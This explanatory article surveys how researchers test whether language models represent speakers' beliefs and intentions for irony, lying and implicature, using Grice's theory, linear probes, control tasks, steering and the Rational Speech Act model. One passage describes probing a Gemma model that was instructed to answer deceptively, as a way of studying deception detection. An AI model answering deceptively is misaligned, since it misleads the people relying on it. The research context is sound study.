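# How language models represent what speakers believe and intend, and whether they use it to work out what is meant

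## What speakers say, believe and intend, and how a model's activations are read

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from the words they say. People do it all day without noticing, relying on guesses about what the speaker believes and wants. Researchers have begun to look for a comparable process inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They look for numbers inside the model that track a speaker's beliefs and aims and affect the model's answers.

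Suppose Ada says "Lovely weather" to Ben on three occasions. The first time, they are both out in the sun, and she believes the weather is good and wants Ben to agree. The second time, they are sharing an umbrella in a downpour. She believes the weather is awful, knows Ben can see that it is, and is grumbling. The third time, it is pouring again, but Ben is in a windowless office and Ada, on the phone, wants him to walk over to her so that she can stay dry. She again believes the weather is awful, but wants Ben to believe the opposite. Someone who knew only Ada's words couldn't distinguish the three cases. Also knowing the weather and her opinion of it wouldn't distinguish the last two, which differ only in what Ben can see and what Ada wants him to think.

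### Saying and meaning

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he holds that what a speaker has said is close to the conventional meaning of the words, but also depends on context. To know what a speaker has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. By this standard, Ada says the same thing every time, apart from the date and place, which is that the weather here and now is lovely. What she means can be different from what she says. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply contains no accusation, but the speaker may well mean that the friend is the type to steal.

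Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argues that a speaker means something when the speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. He uses examples to show why wanting the audience to believe something isn't enough. A man who drops somebody else's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe that its owner did it, but nobody would say he meant that by the handkerchief, because his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention. Even an intention that is meant to be recognised may not be enough. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he has let her know it rather than told her. The audience's recognition of the intention must also help produce the belief, which Grice shows by comparing a photograph with a drawing.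 A photograph of a man being too familiar with Mr. X's wife would convince Mr. X even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took the person who drew it to be informing him of something, and not doodling.

The effect a speaker intends need not be a belief. A host who points a visitor to the door means something by it, because the visitor leaves on seeing what the host wants. Throwing a banknote out of the window to get a greedy visitor out of the room doesn't count as meaning something, because the visitor leaves to get the money. A communicative intention is what a speaker wants the hearer to believe, feel or do by recognising that the speaker wants it.

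By this definition, Ada means exactly what she says on the phone, because she wants Ben to believe that the weather is lovely, and to believe it because he recognises that she is telling him so. But she doesn't believe it herself. Her further aim of getting Ben to do the walking is not part of her meaning, because Grice counts only the speaker's primary intention, not what the speaker hopes will follow from it. In the umbrella example, Ada believes what she means, but it differs from what she says.

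Hearers ordinarily expect speakers to follow Grice's rule "Do not say what you believe to be false," and both of Ada's remarks in the rain break it. She breaks it openly under the umbrella, which is irony and prompts Ben to look for something else she could mean. Her remark on the phone is a lie because she hides that she is breaking the rule, and Ben is liable to be misled. To tell irony from a lie, he needs the words, the context, some background knowledge and an idea of what he and Ada both know.

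Grice allows that a hearer may grasp the implied meaning intuitively, without going through such reasoning step by step, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. His theory describes what would justify Ben's conclusion and leaves open how Ben reaches it. Similarly, a language model's answer does not show how the model reached it. If a model is given the umbrella scene and answers that Ada was joking, it may have worked out what Ada believes and compared that with her words, or it may have learned from its training text that "lovely weather" close to "downpour" is usually a joke. Both routes lead to the same answer on that scene, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at the computation, or at least at many more scenes.

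### Inside a language model

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including its answer to a question about what Ada meant.

Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network whose workings Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out in a survey of the field. Each token starts as a vector, a list of what are typically thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

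$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is what the vectors have become once the attention part has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add and do not replace, the vector at layer 20 equals the starting vector plus everything that the first 20 layers contributed. A piece of information that layer 10 wrote in can therefore still be there at layer 20, unless something in between cancelled it, whether or not any later layer does anything with it.

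The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side, and they are the only place where information moves from one token to another. For each token a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to and including that one, scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one:

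$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of the query. The head then adds up the values in these proportions and writes the result into the residual stream at the current token. At the word "weather" in the umbrella scene, a head might put 0.7 of its weight on "pouring", 0.2 on "Ada" and the remainder on everything else, and the vector at "weather" would then carry information about rain. The other part, the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately; Barez and colleagues credit it with transforming information and often with retrieving facts.

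An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for a token at a given layer or head. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation while the model runs. Interpreting them is harder, because a single number in the vector rarely stands for one thing.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest tool for the job. The researcher collects a few hundred or thousand short texts, labels each one (1 if the speaker believes the weather is good, 0 if not), runs them through the model and saves the activation at, say, the last token. A small classifier then has to predict the label from the activation. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who looked for the beliefs of story characters in the attention heads of the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, used the usual form:

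$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number called the bias. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability.

For example, a probe on two-dimensional activations might have weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = -0.5$. For a text with activation $(1.5, 0.5)$, the weighted sum plus bias is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, so the probe gives "believes the weather is good" a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. For a text with activation $(0.2, 1.0)$, the sum is $0.4 - 1 - 0.5 = -1.1$, and the probability is about 0.25. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

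A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If half of the texts carry each label, guessing yields 50%, which is chance accuracy. If 80% of the speakers like the weather, a probe that always outputs "good" scores 80% without using the activations. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples may also fit any set of labels, so researchers test it on held-out data, which was not used in training.

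A probe's score depends heavily on how the test data are held out. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, probed for what the sender of a message wanted from the model, using 120 messages. Each pair of messages ended in identical words, and only an earlier clause, in one of eight wordings, revealed what the sender wanted. Kwon trained the probe on seven wordings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that counted words scored 0.48, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 of a small Qwen model and 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the test wordings into the training data, the probe scored 1.00 at layer 6 too, so the improvement at that layer came from vocabulary. Kwon also measured chance performance, which others assume, by retraining on shuffled labels. The best shuffled run reached 0.61 at one layer, so a score of 0.60 there would not have been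 evidence that the model represents what the sender wants.

### Control tasks

Shuffling labels is one version of a more general idea, the control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used control tasks to test how much of a probe's success comes from the representation and how much from the probe's own capacity to memorise. The probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's chatbots. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 17. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

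A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a larger, nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one good reason the work on beliefs and intentions mostly uses linear probes.

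*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, though in English it can be either, and that the ideal solver of such a task would only memorise. The objection has some merit. A control has to fit whatever shortcut the researcher suspects, so a random tag for each word would be a poor match anyway for a speaker's belief, which depends on a whole scene.

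*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), an example of current practice, uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. The probes might be relying on an activation's position, since earlier activations succeed more often. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, so that a probe can score well just by detecting the position. A second shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes score higher than the second control by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Ada, the equivalent would be to shuffle the belief labels among scenes that all contain rain, including some where she has not looked outside yet. A probe that had only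 detected the rain would do no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

### Changing the activations

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so its success shows only that the activations correlate with what it predicts. To find out whether an activation affects the output, researchers change it and measure how the output changes.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ can be the probe's own weight vector, $w$. In the example, the probe gave 0.25 for the activation $(0.2, 1.0)$. Adding half of $w$, which is $(1, -0.5)$, produces $(1.2, 0.5)$, for which the probe gives 0.80. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ always raises the probe's output, so the experiment tests how steering affects what the model writes next. Zhu and colleagues picked the attention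 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's activations along the chosen direction by a multiple of their normal spread in that direction. They also tried random directions for comparison, because a large enough shift in any direction can change what a model writes.

The other common candidate is a difference of means, which is the average activation over texts where the speaker believes the weather is good minus the average over texts where the speaker does not. If these averages are $(1.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$, the difference is $(1.0, -0.2)$, which points in a somewhat different direction from $w$. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, such as cheerful vocabulary, while a probe's weights emphasise whatever separates the groups most reliably. The choice between them can decide the result. Kwon failed with a difference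 of means at layer 24, where the probe performed best, and succeeded with probe weights at layer 30. Kwon did not test the two changes separately, so it is unclear which of them was responsible for the success.

A steering direction that works on one set of texts may fail on another. A single intervention can also change several things in the model at once, and produce the expected behaviour through a process the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

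Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the umbrella scene and the same scene in sunshine, then reruns the first with part of its activations replaced by the same part from the second. If the model now answers that Ada was pleased with the weather, the replaced part carried a difference that the answer depends on. The model produced the replacement activations itself, so they are less unusual than the result of adding an arbitrary vector. But the replacement carries over every difference between the two scenes in that part of the activations. To show that Ada's belief changed the answer, rather than the rain, the scenes must differ only in her belief.

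### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a main limitation of probing: a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov criticizes early work for largely assuming that decodable information is used.

Probes can find information that a model does not use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

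A single probe can rely both on features that affect a language model's answers and on features that have little effect on them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. The study split the probe's direction into many smaller components and ranked them twice, once by how strongly the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two components appeared in the top 16 of both lists. Removing components that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of components that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap is partly due to the design, since the shared components were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive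 to them. Still, much of what this probe relied on had little to do with the model's answers.

Suppose researchers write 2,000 scenes in which Ada says "Lovely weather", and a probe at layer 18 of a model recovers whether she believes it. The probe is right 97% of the time on new wordings, compared with 52% with shuffled labels. The researchers then take the umbrella scene, steer layer 18 towards "believes the weather is good" and ask the model what Ada meant. If the answer depended on that belief, the model should now say that she was sincerely pleased with the weather. It still answers that she was joking about the rain, at every steering strength that leaves its sentences coherent.

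The model may get its answer from "pouring" next to "lovely", while Ada's belief sits in the residual stream without affecting that answer. The intervention could also have failed for other reasons. Later layers may use a second copy of the belief at another token, the model may have settled its answer by layer 12, before the intervention at layer 18, or the direction may have been wrong, as Kwon's first attempt was. The researchers can try other layers and directions, and they can transplant activations from a scene in which Ada has just left a windowless room and honestly thinks the sun is shining. Until one of these tests changes the model's answer, they can claim only that Ada's belief is decodable.

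## Sincerity, error, lying, irony and implicature compared

Of Ada's three remarks about the weather, one was sincere, one was ironic and one was a lie. The same two words could also be a mistake, a true statement that misleads, a line in a play or a hint. The table sorts these seven cases by whether Ada believes what she says, whether she wants Ben to believe it, and whether she wants him to notice a difference, usually between what she says and what she believes.

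| Case | The scene in which Ada says "Lovely weather" | Does she believe it? | Does she want Ben to believe it? | Does she want Ben to notice a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | She and Ben are out in the sun. | Yes | Yes | There is none. |
| Honest mistake | She saw the sun an hour ago and doesn't know that it is now pouring. | Yes | Yes | She knows of none. |
| Lie | It is pouring, and Ben is on the phone in a windowless office. | No | Yes | No, she hides it. |
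| Misleading with a true statement | The sun is out. Ben asks if he can leave his coat behind, and Ada knows that a storm is minutes away. | Yes | Yes | No, she hides that she expects him to get wet. |
| Verbal irony | She and Ben are sharing an umbrella in a downpour. | No | No | Yes, he should see that she thinks the opposite. |
| Fiction or pretence | She is on stage in a summer scene, Ben is in the audience, and rain is hitting the roof. | No, but it doesn't matter | No, only to imagine it | He should know it is a play, but she isn't commenting on the rain. |
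| Implicature | The sun is out, and Ben has just suggested lunch in the canteen. | Yes | Yes | Yes, he should see that she means more than she says: she would rather eat outside. |

The last row covers ordinary implicature, in which a speaker means what she says and also means something more. Grice counted irony as implicature too, because an ironic speaker means something she hasn't said.

The honest mistake differs from the sincere assertion only in the weather; Ada's beliefs and intentions are the same in both. Honest mistakes are useful to researchers because they separate Ada's beliefs from the facts. If every remark in a dataset is sincere and true, her beliefs always match the facts, and a probe that seems to detect her belief may instead be detecting the weather.

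Lies can help in the same way, because a lie can be true by accident. According to the usual definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner thinks his comrade is hiding with his cousins but tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade really is there, yet by the usual definition the prisoner lied. Three experiments in Turri and Turri's *The Truth about Lying* suggest instead that a lie does have to be false. The case belongs in a test under either definition. For example, Ada might think the weather is bad but tell Ben on the phone that it is lovely, unaware that the sun has just come out, and so say something true that she believes is false.

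Philosophers also disagree about whether a liar has to want the hearer to believe the lie. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant may not want anybody to believe it, but some philosophers still call it a lie. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn treats only one condition as widely accepted, which is that a liar asserts something she disbelieves. The "no" in the belief column is therefore the least disputed part of the row for lies.

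### Telling irony from a lie

Ada doesn't believe what she says either on the phone or under the umbrella, so the lie and the joke differ in what she wants Ben to do with the remark. According to Nakassis and Snedeker (2002), an ironic speaker, unlike a deceiver, intends the hearer to work out the speaker's attitude from the remark. Ada's intention depends on what she thinks Ben knows, since she can hardly expect to fool him about rain she knows he is standing in.

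*Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) uses stories in which a child has skipped a chore, an adult knows it, and the child says something like "I did a great job cleaning up my room." The child knows that the adult knows in the joke version but not in the lie version. The chore is undone in both, and the experimenters read the last line in a neutral tone, so participants can't use the facts or the tone of voice to tell the lie from the joke.

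The participants were 39 young people with Williams syndrome, Prader–Willi syndrome or an intellectual disability of unknown cause. Of these, 35 classified both lies correctly, but only 4 classified both jokes correctly. Most called every false statement a lie. An experimenter who used only the lie stories would have concluded that they recognised lies very well.

The participants did much better when Sullivan and colleagues asked directly whether the child in the story knew that the adult knew. On that question, 22 of the 39 were right in at least three of the four stories, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. So some of them apparently had the information that separates a lie from a joke but didn't apply it. In most earlier studies of other children, too, they understood such mental states about two years before they could tell lies from jokes. Similarly, Ada's view of what Ben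 knows could be decodable from a language model's activations but have no influence on the model's answer.

Mistakes about irony can also show whether a hearer misjudged the speaker's belief or the speaker's intention. Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026), in *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, told 168 children aged 6 to 10 stories, including one in which a boy adds a block to a girl's tower, it collapses, and she says "You did a great job". For this story and a similar one ending in "Thank you very much", six-year-olds recognised both that the girl was dissatisfied and that she was criticising the boy in 40.4% of their classifiable responses, and ten-year-olds did so in 83.3%. Children who missed both usually took the remark as sincere, so they got the speaker's belief wrong. Zhao and colleagues also describe an earlier study that asked children whether a sarcastic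 remark was true, whether the speaker believed it, and whether the speaker was trying to convince the listener. About 72% of responses in that study amounted to taking the sarcasm for deception, which gets the belief right but the intention wrong.

The tower story has a weakness that the chore stories avoid. The tower stands in one version and collapses in the other, so a child or a language model could answer correctly by noticing that praise follows a collapse, without any idea of what the girl thinks.

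Nakassis and Snedeker warn against treating distinctions like those in the table as a theory of how people understand irony. Adults sometimes interpret ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones, so it is doubtful that they work through these distinctions one at a time.

### When the speaker believes what she says

Lies and most irony involve a gap between what a speaker says and what she believes, but implicature need not. When someone suggests lunch in the canteen and Ada answers "Lovely weather", she believes what she says, but she means that she wants to eat outside. Comparing her words with her beliefs would show no gap and would not reveal that meaning.

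It also can't detect when someone misleads with a true statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers count this as a lie because it falsely implies that she hasn't seen him, though by the usual definition it isn't one. Like Ada when she hints about lunch, Mary believes what she says and wants the hearer to conclude something more, but unlike Ada, she doesn't believe that further conclusion. A hearer therefore has to work out what is implied before comparing it with the speaker's beliefs.

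Irony can also occur when a speaker's words match her belief. Suppose someone at a party asks a woman whether she likes the sappy pop song playing, and she replies in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, I love this kind of music." She does love it, but she means that she doesn't. The philosopher David Simpson has called this an indirect lie. Comparing words with belief is still a reasonable test for ordinary irony and lying, but for implicature a researcher has to look for something else, such as whether the model represents what the speaker knows and what she could have said instead.

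### The Rational Speech Act model

The idea that hearers think about what a speaker could have said has a mathematical form. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed what researchers now call the Rational Speech Act model, or RSA. It describes a listener who imagines a speaker, who in turn imagines a simpler listener who takes everything literally. If $u$ is an utterance and $m$ is a state of affairs the speaker might want to convey, then

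$$P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid u) \propto T(u,m)\,P(m),$$

$$P_S(u \mid m) \propto P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid u)^{\alpha},$$

$$P_L(m \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The first line gives the beliefs of a literal listener. $T(u,m)$ is 1 if the utterance is literally true in that state and 0 if it isn't, and $P(m)$ is the probability of the state before anyone spoke. The second line describes a speaker who prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right state, and $\alpha$ sets how strong that preference is. The third line uses Bayes' rule to describe the actual listener, who infers which state would have led such a speaker to choose these words. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are scaled so the probabilities add up to one.

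Suppose a speaker must use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, with $\alpha = 1$ and all three objects equally likely. She chooses among the true words in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of objects a word applies to. If she means the blue square, she says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each apply to two objects. If she means the blue circle, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 and "circle", which applies to only one object, has a weight of 1, so she says "blue" a third of the time. A listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 60% and the blue circle 40%. He leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". This is a small implicature, and the speaker believes what she says.

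Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, who saw three objects and placed bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group's bets measured $P(m)$, by asking which object somebody meant by a word the participants didn't know. A third group heard a word they knew and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speaker bets and at 0.99 with the listener bets. Excluding the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, which are the easiest to get right, lowered the listener correlation to 0.87. These results are good evidence about games with three objects and one-word messages, but weaker evidence about conversation in general.

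Like Grice's theory, the RSA formulas don't specify how a hearer reaches an interpretation. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank call RSA a description of a language user's competence and note that many procedures could implement it.

### A listener who allows for irony

In this basic form, RSA can't interpret irony. "The weather is lovely" is false if the weather is awful, so the literal listener gives "awful" a probability of zero. A speaker who wants to convey "awful" would then never say "lovely", and the actual listener multiplies his expectation of awful weather by zero, however confident he was. He concludes that Ada means the weather is lovely. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that the listener rules out every meaning that is literally incompatible with the words. They also give an example in which a language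 model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, made the same error. A teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a student who did poorly on an entrance exam, and the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the teacher meaning that the student is smart and 0.002 to the ironic reading. This is a single example from a small model, so it is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The remedy is to let the listener be unsure what kind of speaker he is dealing with. Goodman and Frank add a variable $s$ for the type of speaker:

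$$P_L(m, s \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid m, s)\,P(m)\,P(s).$$

They mostly use $s$ for the topic. If somebody complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener considers both that she is reporting a price and that she is expressing a feeling about it. He settles on the feeling because the price is implausible. The same method works when $s$ stands for sincerity. Let $m$ be Ada's opinion of the weather, good or bad, and let $s$ be sincere or ironic.

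These numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of remarks are ironic. A sincere Ada says "lovely" half the time when she thinks the weather is good and never when she thinks it is bad. An ironic Ada says it 30% of the time when she thinks the weather is bad and never when she thinks it is good. Under the umbrella, Ben is 95% sure that she thinks the weather is bad.

| What Ada thinks | How she is speaking | Probability before she speaks | Chance that she says "lovely" | Product |
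|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Ironically | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 0.30 | 0.0285 |
| Bad | Sincerely | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Ironically | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Sincerely | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.051, and irony accounts for 0.0285 of that, or about 56%. If Ben had been only 50% sure that Ada disliked the weather, the products would have been 0.015 for irony and 0.225 for sincerity, and irony would have come out at about 6%. In general, if $b$ is the probability that she thinks the weather is bad, then

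$$\frac{P(\text{ironic} \mid \text{"lovely"})}{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{"lovely"})} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.90 \times 0.50} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{1}{15} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Ben has to be about 94% sure that Ada dislikes the weather before irony becomes more likely than sincerity, and at 99% the probability of irony is about 87%. He needs such strong evidence about her belief because sincere remarks are much more common than ironic ones. Hearing "lovely" also lowers his confidence that she dislikes the weather from 95% to 56%, because there is now a fair chance that she enjoys rain.

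This listener does not consider the possibility of lying. To include it, suppose that 80% of remarks are sincere, 10% ironic and 10% lies. When Ada thinks the weather is bad, 30% of her ironic remarks are "lovely" if she thinks Ben can see the rain, and 30% of her lies are "lovely" if she thinks he can't. Ben is again 95% sure that she thinks the weather is bad. If he is also 90% sure that she thinks he can see the rain, the probabilities are 53% for irony, 6% for a lie and 41% for sincerity. If he is only 10% sure of that, as he might be on the phone, the figures for irony and lying swap and sincerity stays at 41%. More certainty about Ada's opinion of the weather would make sincerity less likely but would not change the ratio between irony and lying, which depends only on how sure Ben is that she thinks he can see the rain.

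A listener can also arrive at an ironic meaning without considering what the speaker wants. The variable in the model by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues is a rhetorical strategy $r$, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration. Each strategy has its own rule for getting from words to meaning, and the irony rule turns "amazing" into "terrible" during a blizzard. The listener weights the strategies by how likely they are given the context $c$ and the words:

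$$P_L(m \mid c,u) = \sum_r P_L(m \mid c,u,r)\,P(r \mid c,u).$$

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues see it as an advantage that the listener doesn't need to know why a speaker is being ironic. This complicates the study of language models, because a model that learned to recognise irony from the context and the words, and then to reverse the meaning, would often give the right answer without representing any intention.

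### Five premises and their rivals

The thesis under test is that a language model interprets remarks by relating them to what the speaker believes and wants. It has five premises:

1. The model separates what someone believes from what is true.
2. It separates what someone believes from what they say.
3. It represents what the speaker wants from the hearer.
4. It combines these pieces of information.
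5. It lets its interpretation depend on the result.

Research on children has produced a similar list. *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts* describes a proposal that to understand irony, a child has to detect the falsehood, avoid mistaking it for an error or a deception, and understand another person's beliefs. Irony and lying require all five premises. An ordinary implicature doesn't require the speaker's words to differ from her beliefs, because she believes what she says.

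Each premise can also be explained without assuming that the model represents a speaker's beliefs, and older irony software shows that such explanations are realistic. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) describes programs that looked for irony by counting words, punctuation marks and emoticons, and reports that features like these proved effective in much of the research. Those programs did not represent anybody's beliefs. A large language model can learn the same patterns from its training text, along with many that nobody has listed.

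Word cues and memorised plots are the main alternative explanations for evidence that a model represents belief separately from truth. A story in which somebody is wrong about something usually contains phrases such as "while she was out" or "without her noticing". Psychologists have also written many false-belief stories with the same plot, in which someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A model may have learned that the right answer in such stories is the first place, and a probe trained on them could then be detecting the plot rather than the belief. Stories with almost the same wording, in which the character sees the change, help to distinguish the two.

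A model could recognise irony without separating the speaker's belief from her words, most obviously by detecting a clash of sentiment. One feature that Zeng and Li describe counts how often positive and negative wording meet in a text, and it would pick up "lovely" next to "downpour". Suppose that Ada is a farmer, that it hasn't rained for three months, and that she says "Lovely weather" in the same downpour. The clash is still there, but her belief has changed. With a 5% chance that she thinks the weather is bad, Ben's calculation puts the probability of irony well under 1%. A model that still labels her remark a joke is probably reacting to the clash. A case where irony is likely without a clash is just as useful, such as Ada saying "Lovely weather" in brilliant sunshine when Ben knows she hates heat.

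A model might recognise lies and jokes by the cues that tend to accompany them, without representing what the speaker wants. For irony, Zeng and Li mention words such as "really", "definitely" and "indeed", the habit of thanking or congratulating people ironically, and phrases that are almost always ironic, such as a Chinese idiom that says honourable people are forgetful. Stories about lies often give the speaker a motive, such as fear of punishment, so a probe that seems to detect the intention to deceive may be detecting that the speaker is in trouble. The labels can also be unreliable. Many irony datasets rely on hashtags that the writers added themselves, and a probe trained on such labels would learn which posts people tag as sarcastic rather than which are sarcastic. In the worst case that Zeng and Li report, trained linguists found only 16% of the tweets tagged as sarcasm to be unambiguously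 sarcastic.

A model can represent what a speaker said and what she believes without representing whether the two match. Suppose Ada calls the weather "lovely" or "awful", and believes it is good or bad. Write $+1$ for "lovely" and for "good", and $-1$ for "awful" and for "bad". She believes what she says when the two numbers match. A linear probe given only these numbers would compute a score $a \cdot \text{said} + c \cdot \text{believed} + d$, which should be positive for matches and negative for mismatches. But the scores of the two matching cases add up to $2d$, and so do the scores of the two mismatching cases. To get all four cases right, $2d$ would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. If a linear probe on the model's activations does get all four right, either an earlier part of the model has already computed the comparison or the probe is using a cue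 that correlates with it.

A dataset in which Ada always says "Lovely weather" can't test whether a model combines her belief with her remark, because her belief about the weather alone determines whether she believes what she says. A probe trained to detect either one would also detect the other. A model may also have memorised the whole combination as a stock joke. This is less likely with unfamiliar combinations, such as a collector who is delighted by a stamp because it is misprinted and calls it "a disaster" to annoy the dealer.

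Even a model that computes the comparison may not use it. Its answer could come from any of the cues above, just as Sullivan's participants seem to have relied on a rule that false statements are lies. Researchers can test for this with steering or interchange interventions. People may not always use the comparison either. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* argues that the steps to an interpretation can rest on what the context makes most accessible, without any assumptions about the speaker's mind. If so, Ben may sometimes get the joke from the rain and the word "lovely", and work out what Ada believes only when that quick reading doesn't make sense.

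## What probes and steering show about the beliefs of narrators and characters

The first premise is that a model separates what someone believes from what is true. Most of the evidence on this comes from simple stories in which a character is unaware that something has changed. Even in these stories, it is easy to mistake whose belief a probe detects, because a few lines of fiction can involve the beliefs of as many as five parties.

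### Five holders of a belief

Suppose a café worker writes a story about his colleague Noor: "I filled Noor's milk pitcher from a new carton of oat milk. For some reason the carton had almonds on it. Noor had her back to me, so she thinks she's steaming the soy milk she poured earlier."

In the story, the narrator believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and Noor believes it contains soy milk. An attentive reader concludes from the almonds on the carton that it contains almond milk. The author put the almonds there for readers to notice, so the author agrees with the reader about what is true in the story but doesn't believe there is a real pitcher. The language model that processes the text could hold a fifth set of beliefs, if it has beliefs at all.

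Literary critics call a narrator like this one unreliable. He is mistaken, whereas a dishonest narrator would know that the milk was almond and write "oat" anyway. The oracle label is based on what an all-knowing reader would judge true, so "The pitcher contains oat milk" is labeled false here, although the narrator believes and asserts it. In most stories the narrator is right about everything, so the narrator's beliefs, the text's literal claims and the oracle label agree. A probe trained on such stories could be detecting any of the three. The café worker's story would help to tell them apart. If the probe's output is high for "oat milk", it is probably detecting what the narrator claims, while a high output for "almond milk" would suggest that it is detecting what is true in the story.

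The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, the starting point for this line of work, used stories whose narrator is always right. Two later studies that build on it did the same, so none of the three tested whether models keep a narrator's beliefs apart from the truth of the story.

Treating the oracle label as the model's own belief also requires separate evidence, because a model might represent the almond milk in the same way as Noor's opinion, as one more fact about a story. Zhu and colleagues equate the two, and so does *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which concludes from their results that the models can appreciate that a character's belief differs from the models' own.

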